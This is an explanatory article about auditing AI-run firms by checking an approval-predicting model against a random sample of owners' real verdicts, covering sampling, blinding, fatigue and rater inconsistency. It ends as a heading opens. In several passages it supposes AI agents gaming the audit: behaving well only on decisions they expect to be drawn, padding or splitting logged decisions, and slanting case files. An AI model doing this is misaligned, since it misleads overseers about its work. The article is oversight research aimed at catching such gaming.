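# Checking predictions of principals' approval against a random sample of their real judgements

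## Predicted approval, real approval and the random check

A spot check of predicted approval is a way to audit an organisation in which AI systems make most of the decisions. The people the organisation acts for do not have time to read everything it does, so a model estimates whether they would approve of each decision. To test those estimates, an auditor draws a random sample of decisions, asks the people for their own verdicts and compares these with the model's. The statistics are those of an ordinary opinion poll. Writers on AI safety and forecasting developed the idea of combining polling statistics with a model that predicts someone's verdict, mostly in the 2010s.

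### Why principals cannot review everything

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf an organisation acts, such as an owner, a board or a client, or a citizen where the organisation does public work. Owners were delegating long before AI. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) explains that corporate law encourages them to, because a manager with discretion can react to events that a fixed rule would miss. An owner can tell a manager to buy materials at the lowest price before a certain date, but nobody could list beforehand the thousands of other factors that can turn the purchase into a loss. The drawback is that the owner's wishes are not written down in full, so an auditor who wants to know whether the owner would have approved of a particular purchase has to ask or guess.

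AI agents now run some firms from day to day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, describes a network of agents called Steve that runs three small digital businesses for a San Francisco startup. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, and the agents handle the rest. The press release from Skyfall AI describes much the same split. At one of the businesses, two agents kept handing the same website update back and forth, and Steve eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent would step in. Some owners would be glad of that, but others might want a say before the software changes which agents are in charge.

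Asking the owner about every such decision would take too long. At one minute each, 100,000 decisions need nearly 1,700 hours of reading, which is full-time work for about ten people. People also pay less attention as the requests continue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. People may take more care with their own projects than the testers, who had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, a decline within sessions is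 what one would expect when people click through a long run of permission boxes. When the agent presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Perhaps more of the plans deserve rejection, but people may also look harder at requests that are less frequent and more substantial.

### What a predictor's verdict is worth

An endorsement predictor is a model that estimates whether the principal would approve of a given decision. It uses a record of the decision and what it has learned about the principal, such as past verdicts or written instructions. Its output, the predicted approval, is either a yes or no or a probability such as 0.9. Unlike a human reviewer, it can assess every decision the organisation makes.

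Suppose the model marks 96% of cases as approved. That figure alone is no evidence of what the principals would approve. A model that marked every case as approved would score 100%. A model trained on the verdicts of a board that has since left might consistently score 96% while predicting the wrong people's judgements. The output would not reveal either problem. Adding a second model helps little if both were trained on the same material, since they can share a mistake.

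Anthropic could measure how well its automated check worked because the researchers had planted plainly dangerous commands, so they knew the right answers in advance. A refund or a change of supplier has no right answer to look up, so someone has to show the principal the decision. The principal's verdict under a fixed review procedure is the real judgement. It is based on a case file, the record of the decision that the auditor submits for review. A false approval occurs when the predictor predicted approval but the principal disapproves, and a false disapproval is the reverse. False approvals are usually more worrying, because the principals would have objected to those decisions and would otherwise never have heard about them.

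### Where the design came from

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, starts with the usual ways of supervising an autonomous system. The system can run unsupervised, follow a human's instructions, or act on its own while a human watches and overrides it if necessary. Christiano added another option, in which the system flips a biased coin each time it needs a human's opinion. It sends a human the relevant context and asks for a verdict only if the coin comes up heads, which has a very small probability, say 0.001%. The verdict may arrive long after the decision. Whether or not it asks, the system bases the current decision on its prediction of what the human would say if asked.

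Because people judge only a random sample of decisions, one person can oversee many machines and spend hours on a choice that a machine made in seconds. There is no hurry, so a group can also do the judging, and Christiano raises the possibility of a "democracy-in-the-loop".

Although the system acts on the prediction regardless, Christiano argues that the human should sometimes be asked so that the predictor has a real event to predict. As long as the predictor cannot predict how the coin will land, "what would the human say?" amounts to "what will the human say if the coin lands heads and they are asked?" The consultations also keep the human in practice and supply training data. If the predictor is strong, any failure of the system is either a wrong prediction or a mistake that the human would have made too. The system therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions.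 Christiano expected good enough predictors to exist by the time AI reached broadly human level, but offered no guarantee for any system before that.

Gooen (2018), in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, arrived at a similar arrangement from forecasting. In his example, a thorough and trusted reviewer called Samantha scores research papers from 1 to 10, but there are too many for her to review them all. Other people therefore predict her scores as probability distributions, and each paper has a 10% chance of being sent to her. In the simplest version, the predictors have a month to predict her scores for 100 papers, and then ten are chosen at random for her to rate. After a few rounds, outsiders can see how accurate the predictors are and how far to rely on them for the papers she doesn't review. Because she reviews so few, she can spend longer on each, perhaps forty hours instead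 of the usual four. Gooen also considered letting the judge pick the most doubtful predictions to check instead of drawing at random. That could be more efficient, but predictors might then save their effort for the cases they expected the judge to pick.

*Part 2: Amplifying Generalist Research via Forecasting* reports a small trial in which people predicted what Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher, would conclude about ten claims from a book on the industrial revolution. A random draw then chose eight of the ten for her to investigate, and the forecasters did not know in advance which these would be. One group of 19, recruited mostly from people already interested in forecasting, did fairly well, with a combined forecast that scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. A group of online crowdworkers scored about as badly as giving 5% to something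 that happens. The crowdworkers were at a disadvantage because nobody had told them whose verdicts they were predicting, and the test was very small, with only eight claims and one judge. But both groups had submitted full sets of forecasts, and the large difference in their accuracy showed only when the forecasts were compared with Van Nostrand's own verdicts. She also reviewed those verdicts, a few after three more hours of research and the others a week later, and barely changed them, so her self-agreement (how often a judge gives the same verdict on the same case twice) was high.

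In *How To Fund Prestige Science* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson proposed a check on a far longer timescale. Each scientific paper would have a small chance of being evaluated by historians some 30 years later, with time to work out how much it mattered. Several groups would work independently, and their median ranking would count. Traders would buy and sell assets that pay out only if the draw selects the paper, in proportion to its eventual rank, so the market price would serve as a running prediction of the historians' verdict. Later historians would check the earlier ones. In *Reforming Academic Incentives*, Hanson restates the idea with judges a hundred years ahead and calls it "more worth trying than known to work". An auditor of an AI-run firm cannot wait that long, but Hanson's scheme shows that a judgement can be better for coming well after the event.

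### A firm with 100,000 decisions a month

In a hypothetical firm run by AI agents, the owners are the principals. The agents make 100,000 decisions a month about prices, refunds, stock and complaints. An endorsement predictor assesses every decision and predicts that the owners would approve of 96,000 and disapprove of 4,000. The auditor draws 400 decisions and sends the case files to the owners.

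The complete list of 100,000 decisions is the sampling frame, and a decision missing from it can never be drawn. The 400 form a simple random sample, meaning that every possible set of 400 decisions had the same chance of being drawn. Each decision therefore had an inclusion probability, a chance fixed before the draw, of 400 in 100,000, or one in 250. With Christiano's coin, the size of the sample varies by chance. If the coin landed heads once in 250 flips on average, the owners would see between 360 and 440 decisions in most months. At his 0.001%, they would see about one a month, and an auditor would wait 33 years for 400 verdicts. That rate might be enough for a very capable predictor that needs hardly any direct observation of the owners, but it is no use to an outsider who wants evidence about that predictor.

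A sample seldom matches the whole exactly. The predictor's own verdicts show how far off a sample tends to be, because the auditor already knows that the predictor approved 96% of the full month's decisions. A random sample of 400 decisions should therefore contain about 384 predicted approvals. In about 95 out of 100 such samples, the count lies between 377 and 391, which is within about two percentage points of the true share. Those two percentage points are the margin of error, which allows for chance differences between samples.

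Normally the auditor does not know the true share and has to estimate it from the sample. Suppose someone who could see only the 400 sampled cases counted 380 predicted approvals, or 95%. The standard formula gives a margin of error of 2.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 92.9% to 97.1%. The 95% describes the method. If the auditor repeatedly drew new samples and calculated a range from each, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true share. This one does, but an auditor with a single sample could not tell whether its range did. The interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, so it would be just as narrow if the owners skimmed their 400 case files.

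### Three uses for the same 400 judgements

The most direct use of the random sample is to measure the predictor's accuracy. The auditor compares each real judgement with the predicted approval for the same decision, counts the false approvals and false disapprovals, and uses these counts to estimate how often the predictor is wrong over the whole month. The estimate also covers the 99,600 decisions that the owners never see, provided that no person or system, including the predictor, could predict which decisions would be drawn.

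The owners may care less about the predictor than about what share of the firm's decisions they would really approve of. To estimate that share, the auditor uses the sample to measure how far the predictions lean towards yes or no, and adjusts the reported 96% accordingly. *AutoEval Done Right* applies the same reasoning to testing machine-learning models, using a small set of human labels to remove the bias from a much larger set of AI-generated ones. This technique, called prediction-powered inference, gave tighter confidence intervals than traditional evaluation. Correcting the rate and measuring the predictor can lead to quite different conclusions, because false approvals and false disapprovals cancel out in a total. The 96% could be almost exactly right even if the predictor predicted disapproval of the wrong 4,000 decisions.

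The firm can also use the judgements to retrain the predictor. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compares his coin with the ordinary method of collecting labelled examples, training a model on them and then deploying it. Those examples become outdated as circumstances change, and some of the patterns in them turn out to be accidental. He proposes to keep labelling a small random share of the live cases and to continue training on those. The predictor makes its predictions before the draw, so each judgement can be used to test it before being used to train it. Retraining on the 400 judgements produces a different model, so the error rate the auditor has just measured applies to the old one. The auditor has to wait for the next month's draw to test the new model, because it has already been trained on these 400.

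All of these uses depend on the owners reaching their verdicts independently of the predictions. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, made this an explicit condition when restating Christiano's design in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). Whoever supplies the judgement may look at the same case as the predictor, but the predictor's answer must not influence the judgement. An owner who sees "predicted: approve" at the top of a case file may go along with it, and the auditor would then count the prediction as correct.

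## Getting a judgement from the principal that is worth comparing against

The owners of the firm now have 400 case files to judge. Hiding the predictions keeps their verdicts independent, but the verdicts also depend on which owner answers, what information the file includes about the decision, and how long the owner spends on it. The auditor should settle all three before drawing the sample, because each can change the verdict and therefore whether the prediction counts as an error.

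### Who judges

A single owner is the simplest judge. If several people own the firm, the auditor needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose three owners each independently object to 10% of decisions. A majority would object to 2.8% of decisions, but at least one owner would object to 27.1%. A predictor that is accurate under majority rule could therefore look very inaccurate if any owner can veto a decision.

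Careful judges often disagree. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read 100 moral dilemmas along with the consequences of each action. Any two of them preferred the same action only 65–69% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Yet they agreed almost perfectly on what would benefit the person described in the dilemma. Owners will probably also agree more about a narrow question, such as whether a particular customer should have received a refund, than about whether the firm behaved well.

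Some disagreements arise because people interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that when companies collect human ratings to train language models, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each rater would answer consistently, so asking the same question twice would not expose the problem. An auditor can ask a few owners to explain in their own words what they thought they were approving.

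Discussion can also help, as long as the judges first reach their verdicts separately. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled examples independently, then discussed their disagreements and resolved nearly all of them. 69% of the changes went in the same direction, apparently because one expert had found a contradiction that the other had missed. A board could discuss its split verdicts in the same way.

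For a public body or a company with thousands of shareholders, the auditor can randomly sample both the decisions and the people who judge them. Asking one random citizen about each decision takes little effort, but if 65% of citizens would approve of a decision, even the best yes-or-no prediction will match a random citizen only 65% of the time. The auditor can instead use a panel's majority verdict on each decision, or have the predictor estimate the share of citizens who would approve.

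### Abstentions and decisions that could go either way

If a form offers only "approve" and "disapprove", even an owner with no opinion will pick one. Ghafouri and colleagues review decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no settled view on, and the results shifted dramatically once "I don't know" became an option. Owners might want to abstain because they don't care, because the file lacks a fact they need, or because they would accept either verdict. A separate box for each reason is useful because the auditor can then look up a missing fact, for example, or record an owner's indifference as a finding.

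The last of these cases, in which more than one rating is reasonable, is called rating indeterminacy. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what happens when an evaluator tests a language model against human raters who had to pick a single answer. Say 60% of shareholders tick "approve" for a goodwill refund. Perhaps 60% think the refund was right and 40% think it was wrong, or perhaps all of them find both answers reasonable and 60% happened to tick "approve". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, even if nobody makes a mistake. A model may also choose differently from people in such cases, and the evaluator would then record disagreements where there are none.

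In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the authors used human ratings to choose which model should stand in for the raters. When raters had to pick a single answer, as is usual, the chosen models performed up to 31% worse than those chosen when raters could mark every answer they found reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, reports simulations that added a "maybe" option for items where both yes and no seemed reasonable. With that option, one rating per item worked as well as three on the yes-or-no form. A spot check tests one predictor rather than choosing among several, so the option may save fewer ratings there, but adding it takes almost no effort.

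The auditor still has to decide in advance how to count the extra answers. In the firm, "I would accept either" can count as approval, since the owner has no objection to what the agents did. Abstentions are harder to count. Suppose the owners object to 23 of the 384 decisions that the predictor marked as approved, and abstain on another 20. The rate of false approvals is 6% if they would have approved all 20 and 11% if they would have disapproved of all 20. Replacing the 20 with fresh cases would hide that uncertainty, and the replacements would probably be easier to judge.

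### What goes into the case file

When a file leaves something out, people fill the gap with their own assumptions. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. One participant came to treat a patient's expected weekly working hours as a sign of their quality of life after the transplant. The paper warns that a person who makes different assumptions at different times can give inconsistent verdicts on the same facts. An owner who reads that the agents dropped a supplier will imagine a reason if the file doesn't give one.

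Wording can affect a principal's judgement even when the facts are complete. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical language. Across pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

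The agent that made the decision is a poor choice to write the case file, because it can get a favourable verdict without lying, by calling a price rise an "adjustment" and leaving out the alternative it rejected. The auditor can instead fill in a fixed template from the firm's logs, recording what the agents decided, what they knew at the time, which alternatives they considered, what the decision cost and whom it affected. For a few cases, two people can write separate files without seeing each other's. If the owners' verdicts depend on which file they read, the fault is in how the files were written.

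The auditor must also decide whether the file should include what happened after the decision. A large order of stock looks foolish once demand has collapsed, but the predictor made its prediction before anyone knew that. If the auditor wants to know whether the owners would have approved at the time, the file should leave out later events. After the owners have given that verdict, the auditor can ask separately for their view in hindsight.

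### Approval now and approval with full information

An owner who spends a few minutes reading even a good case file might reach a different verdict if given a week. Actual approval is what the principal says after reading the file. Informed approval is what the same principal would say after learning every relevant fact and thinking for as long as they liked. Suppose an owner approves a switch to a cheaper packaging supplier, but would have objected on learning that the supplier had let down two similar firms. A predictor with access to the supplier's record might correctly predict that the owner would object if fully informed, but the spot check would count this prediction as a false disapproval because the owner actually approved.

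In 2018 the research organisation Ought and researchers at Oxford tried to predict the judgements people reach after slow, careful thought. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes the work as a step towards training fast AI systems to predict the results of longer human reasoning. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a video lecture that seems useful at first but turns out to be full of errors when a student checks its sources. Careful judgements like this take a long time to collect, so the researchers hoped to train a model on many quick judgements and only a few slow ones.

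They collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, participants estimated whether a quantity, such as the weight of a blue whale, was above or below a given figure. In the other, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, with access to a search engine. Each participant gave a probability within 15 seconds for an estimate or 30 seconds for a political statement. Participants could then revise it twice, taking up to about four minutes in total for an estimate and eight for a statement.

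The results were disappointing. Evans and colleagues scored each model by its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the participant's slow answer. The best model scored 0.123 on the political statements and 0.098 on the estimates, while always guessing 50% scored 0.137 and 0.138. The researchers blamed their dataset, because the slow answers were too similar to the quick ones and real differences between participants were hard to tell from noise. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the models of the time to learn much from the wording. Current language models can use the wording, but the weaknesses in the human answers would remain.

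The researchers also gave a model the correct answers. When it predicted those answers with full confidence, its error was 0.242 on the statements and 0.216 on the estimates, far worse than always guessing 50%. Participants were often unsure or wrong, so the correct answers were a poor guide to what they would say. A model that predicts informed approval could fail a spot check for the same reason if the owners rush their verdicts.

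A check against actual approval can still put limits on how well the model predicts informed approval, if the auditor knows how often more information changes the owners' minds. Suppose the predictions differ from the owners' ordinary verdicts in 6% of cases, and a full briefing reverses the ordinary verdict in 8%. The predictions then differ from the informed verdicts in between 2% and 14% of cases. The figure is 2% if the briefing reverses every verdict the model had predicted wrongly, and 14% if it reverses only verdicts the model had predicted correctly.

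To estimate the 8%, the auditor can choose some of the 400 cases at random and give the owners a much fuller briefing on them after their first verdict. Longer reviews take more time, so this group will be small. Nobody can supply every relevant fact, and whoever selects the facts has some influence over the result. Deliberation can also change a verdict without new facts. In the kidney interviews, two people changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants mattered when the interviewer asked for their reasons. The auditor is measuring the owners' view after a good briefing, which is probably closer to informed approval than a verdict after one minute, but is still not the same.

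### Approval fatigue

More time per case helps only if the owners use it. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, the testers refused only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands and did worse as sessions went on, while the block rate of the company's automated classifier stayed flat. The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that the classifier let through.

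The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Approving the planted command had no effect, because the researchers had changed only the text on the screen. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and the company had an interest in the result. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall in the refusal rate comes from comparing people who saw it early with people who saw it late, not from following the same people as they tired. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click all along.

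Figures from real use support this, though less directly. Users approve nearly all individual permission requests, and 62% have switched the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But an owner with 400 case files is in a similar position, because most of the decisions the firm's agents make are also unobjectionable.

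Fatigue would make the predictor look better than it is. If the owners approved all 400 decisions without reading them, their verdicts would match 384 of the predictions, or 96%, and the auditor would find no false approvals.

The auditor can send the owners fewer cases at a time. At 20 per sitting, the month's sample takes 20 sittings, which the owners can share. The evidence that this would help is indirect, since Anthropic did not compare short and long sessions with the same people. The auditor can gather better evidence by shuffling the cases and recording each one's position in the sitting. If the owners object to 8% of the first five cases in a sitting and 2% of the last five, month after month, the sittings are too long.

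### Hiding the prediction

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how far people go along with a model's suggestions. In their study, 410 annotators marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations, many of them about vaccines and health. Some worked unaided, and others saw suggestions from a language model. Of the labels GPT-4 suggested, 40% were also chosen by a majority of the unaided annotators. Among annotators who saw the suggestions, the figure was 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The suggestions did not save the annotators time.

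The researchers then used the annotators' labels to grade GPT-4. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed labels and wrong ones, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, even though the suggestions were the same in both comparisons. An auditor who showed the owners the predictions would risk inflating the score in the same way. Owners who know their business may be harder to sway than crowdworkers with a difficult labelling task, but hiding the prediction is easy, so there is little reason to take the risk.

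The effect is not always so strong. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), people labelled objects in images after seeing a proposed label. The proposal clearly influenced them in some image collections and hardly at all in another, depending on how ambiguous the objects were. So seeing a prediction might barely change the owners' verdicts on clear cases, but would bias their verdicts on borderline cases, where the auditor most needs an independent view. A statistical correction afterwards removed up to about half of the bias, so avoiding the bias is much better than correcting for it.

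Paying people to be careful doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people who checked AI-suggested labels had a weak tendency to report too few errors, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. People who disliked AI were more accurate, mainly because they corrected more of its errors. An owner enthusiastic about the firm's agents may therefore need blinding more than a sceptical one.

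Blinding has to cover both the prediction and any clues to it. If the auditor puts the doubtful cases at the end of the pile, or labels a file "for closer review", the owners can guess the prediction. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, the experts saw the examples in random order, without the model's prediction or the original label. The firm's auditor can do the same, and can reveal the prediction once the owner has submitted the verdict and can no longer change it.

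### Planted cases and repeat cases

The auditor can check whether the owners are paying attention by adding a few invented decisions that they would certainly reject, such as a refund of ten times the purchase price. These should be kept out of the 400 so that they don't affect the predictor's error rate. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of texts, including a few identical pairs. They gave the identical pairs the expected top score in 46 of 48 judgements. People can evidently stay attentive through a modest amount of work, although identical texts are easy to spot.

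A handful of planted cases is weak evidence that the owners are paying attention. If they reject all ten, their true rate of catching such decisions could still be as low as 74%, and they would have to catch about 30 in a row to raise that lower bound to 90%. Attention is also only part of the problem. Schroeder and colleagues included questions to test whether annotators understood the task, and people failed about 12% of them whether or not they could see the model's suggestions, even though the suggestions changed their labels.

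Repeat cases measure whether an owner gives the same verdict twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Their ratings moved by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. The results in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) are much less reassuring. After three days, ten people chose again between pairs of chatbot answers, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices first marked "slightly better" were so unreliable that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models.

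The largest of these tests, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues' *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), asked 404 people to choose between hypothetical kidney patients in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them. On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some of these departures may have been changes of mind rather than carelessness. Real changes in a principal's views over months are a different problem from inconsistency within a few days, so repeats should come soon enough to rule out most real changes but late enough for the principal to have forgotten the case.

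### How much of the error rate is the owners' own inconsistency

Suppose the owners give the same verdict on 90% of repeat cases. Assume that they have a settled view on each decision, and that on each reading there is a chance *e* that they slip and give the opposite verdict. Slips are random and equally likely in both directions. Two verdicts on the same case then agree if both are right or both are slips:

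(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.9

The solution is *e* = 0.053, so each verdict has about a 5.3% chance of being wrong. Even a perfect predictor, one that always gave the owners' settled view, would match only about 94.7% of their verdicts, so that is the ceiling for any predictor. Researchers who model individual people often allow for inconsistency by dividing the model's score by the person's self-agreement. By that measure the perfect predictor would score 105%, because self-agreement compares two verdicts that could each be wrong, while the predictor's score involves only one.

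The ceiling is much lower in less favourable conditions. Self-agreement was 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If people were choosing between just two options, that would imply a slip rate of 20%, and a perfect predictor would match 80% of their verdicts. Keswani and colleagues' figure of 6–20% is already close to a slip rate, because it compares each answer with the person's usual one.

Suppose the firm's owners object to 23 of the 384 predicted approvals, with no abstentions this time. An auditor would measure a false approval rate of 6%, but most of that would come from the owners' inconsistency, because their slips alone would produce about 20 apparent false approvals even with a perfect predictor. Correcting for the slips gives a real rate of 0.8%, or about three of the 384 decisions, and the difference between 20 and 23 is so small that it could easily be chance.

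That conclusion depends heavily on the 90% self-agreement figure. If it came from 40 repeat cases with 36 matching verdicts, the true rate could plausibly be from 77% to 96%. At 96%, the slip rate would be 2%, and about 16 of the predicted approvals, instead of three, would be real errors.

It depends even more on the assumption that slips are equally likely in both directions. Anthropic's testers mostly erred by approving. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, the less consistent half of the raters was also more permissive, scoring requests about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. This comparison is between different people, so it might only mean that lenient people are less consistent, but it is a reason to doubt that slips cancel out. The table compares the symmetric case with one where the owners never object by mistake but overlook most of the decisions they would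 object to if they read carefully.

| | Random slips both ways | Overlooked objections only |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted approvals the owners would really object to | 0.8% | 36% |
| Chance of objecting to one of these | 94.7% | 16.7% |
| Chance of objecting to any other decision | 5.3% | 0% |
| Objections in the spot check | 6% | 6% |
| Same verdict on a repeat case | 90% | 90% |

The spot check and the repeat cases would give the same results in both columns, although the predictor is nearly perfect in the first and very poor in the second. Planted cases can distinguish the two, because owners in the first column would reject about 95% of the planted decisions and owners in the second perhaps one in six. Real objections are usually subtler than planted ones, so a high rejection rate on the planted cases makes the second column less likely but doesn't rule it out.

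Extra verdicts help only with random slips. If three owners with the same settled view judged every case and the majority decided, random slips would fall from 5.3% to 0.8%. But if each owner noticed only one objection in six, a majority would notice about one in 14, fewer than a single owner would.

### Why a second look at the disagreements misleads

An auditor who finds 23 apparent false approvals may be tempted to send those cases back and ask the owners whether they really meant to object. Based on the table, the owners would object again to only about four. The rate of false approvals would drop from 6% to 1%, and the auditor might conclude that the other 19 objections were slips.

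Suppose the auditor also sends back the 361 decisions that the owners approved. The owners would change their minds about 19 of those and object, which added to the other four brings the total back to 23. The apparent improvement came entirely from asking the owners to reconsider only the verdicts that counted against the predictor. The 1% would be the same in both columns of the table, but in the first it happens to be close to the truth, and in the second it leaves out about 138 decisions that the owners would have objected to.

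Judgements are also biased if the owners can work out why a case has come back. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), annotators labelled social bias in conversations, then reviewed only the cases where they had differed from an AI judge, and came to accept many of the judge's labels. *DyMT-ESB* uses this second phase to describe ambiguous cases and not as its main measure of agreement. That seems right, because the annotators may have noticed good reasons for the judge's labels, or may have taken the return of a case as a hint to change their own.

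A related problem arises when a model's disagreements determine which cases people judge. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), researchers picked extra cases where a Claude model had disagreed with the existing labels, and sent them to human annotators who could not see the model's answers. They warn that Claude's scores on the resulting test must still be interpreted carefully, because its disagreements affected which cases were selected.

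The auditor can avoid this by choosing repeat cases at random from all 400 before comparing any verdicts with the predictions. Owners who want to discuss the 23 objections should do so, since they may learn why the agents' decisions bothered them. But the error rate should be calculated from the verdicts they gave before they knew which cases were in dispute.

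## Drawing the sample so that nobody can foresee it

The owners' verdicts on 400 decisions are evidence about all 100,000 only if nobody could influence which 400 they saw. An agent that knew which refunds would be reviewed could handle those well and the rest badly. Election officials face the same problem when they check a count by hand, and an auditor can use much of their procedure.

### What counts as one decision

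Before anyone can list the firm's decisions, the auditor has to say where one ends and the next begins. A refund is clearly one decision. Replacing a supplier may take an agent forty steps, and an owner who saw only one of them, perhaps an email asking for a delivery date, would find nothing to object to, so the owner needs to see all the steps together. A unit can also be too large. If a month's pricing policy counts as one decision, a single verdict has to cover thousands of price changes. Lindeman and Stark (2012) point out that in elections, a random sample of 100 single ballots can be almost as informative as one of 100 entire precincts, for far less counting. A sensible unit is therefore the smallest piece of work that an owner could judge on its own.

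Each action should belong to exactly one decision. If the auditor instead drew single actions, each with a one in 250 chance, and showed the owners the whole chain around each one, long chains would be overrepresented. A ten-step chain would have a 3.9% chance of being drawn, compared with 0.4% for a one-step refund. Listing each chain once, under its last step, avoids this and ensures the record is complete when the draw takes place.

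The auditor should define what counts as a decision before the month begins, because the firm could improve its results by changing the definition. Say the owners would object to 6,000 of the 100,000 decisions. If the agents began logging every routine price check as a decision and added 100,000 entries that nobody minds, the objection rate would fall from 6% to 3% with no change in how the firm behaves. Agents could also split a questionable $10,000 purchase into twenty harmless-looking ones of $500. Decisions not to act are easy to miss. An ignored complaint produces no reply, so the auditor has to list the complaints received as well as the replies sent.

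### A list that the firm cannot edit

The sampling frame for an election audit is a ballot manifest, which lists the batches of ballots and the number in each. In Lindeman and Stark's example, the first batch holds 230 ballots, so number 254 is the 24th ballot in the second batch. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires counties to keep this list independently of the voting system, seal the ballots in the order they were scanned and document who has had custody of each container. Counties that compare paper ballots with electronic records must also check that the two totals match.

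An AI-run firm's list is harder to trust. Paper ballots exist whether or not a machine counts them, but the only trace of an agent's decision may be an entry that the agent wrote. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit might be "mere theater" without convincing evidence that the underlying records are intact. The auditor can have the agents' tools, such as the bank account and the email server, send records straight to a store where the agents can't change or delete them. The auditor can then check the list's count against outside records. If the bank's records show 31,000 payments and the list has 30,200, the 800 missing payments are unlikely to be a random subset.

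### Why the list must contain decisions taken

Agents often consider several options before they act, so testing the predictor on every option would provide many cases. But the predictor could pass that test and still overstate approval of what the firm actually does.

Suppose the firm has thousands of shareholders, and the predictor estimates what percentage of them would approve of each option. Across options, the true percentage averages 85%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the options have true approval between 82% and 88%. The predictor's errors average zero and also have a standard deviation of 3 points. For each decision, the agents generate 20 options and choose the one with the highest predicted approval.

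Predicted approval varies more than true approval because it includes the predictor's errors. If the errors are independent of the true shares, its standard deviation is

√(3² + 3²) = 4.24 points

If both follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 predictions is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen option therefore has an average predicted approval of 85 + 1.87 × 4.24 = 92.9%. Since the two spreads are equal, on average half of this 7.9-point lead over the mean comes from the option being better and half from the predictor overrating it. The true approval of the chosen option therefore averages 89.0%.

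| Options per decision | Predicted approval of the chosen one | True approval | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 points |
| 5 | 89.9% | 87.5% | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 92.9% | 89.0% | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 95.6% | 90.3% | 5.3 points |

With 20 options per decision, the firm considers two million options a month. In a random sample of those options, the predictor's errors would average about zero, and the auditor would have no reason to doubt the 93%. A sample of decisions taken would reveal the four-point gap. True approval still rises from 85% to 89%, so the shareholders gain from the predictor, but only half as much as the predictions suggest.

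Smith and Winkler (2006) gave the effect one of its names in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a set of test questions. With a set of 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 fresh questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing on 64 questions not used for selection removed the bias on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Asking the owners about decisions already taken works similarly, because their verdicts did not influence the agents' choices.

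The gap can be much larger than four points. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, yet the option it ranks highest is worth nothing. The case is artificial, but the same problem could arise at any firm, because always taking the top-scoring option can lead to situations unlike those where the model was tested.

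A list of decisions taken omits good options that the agents dropped because the predictor wrongly scored them low. To look for these, an auditor can draw a small sample of rejected options and keep its results separate from the main estimate.

### Drawing after the fact

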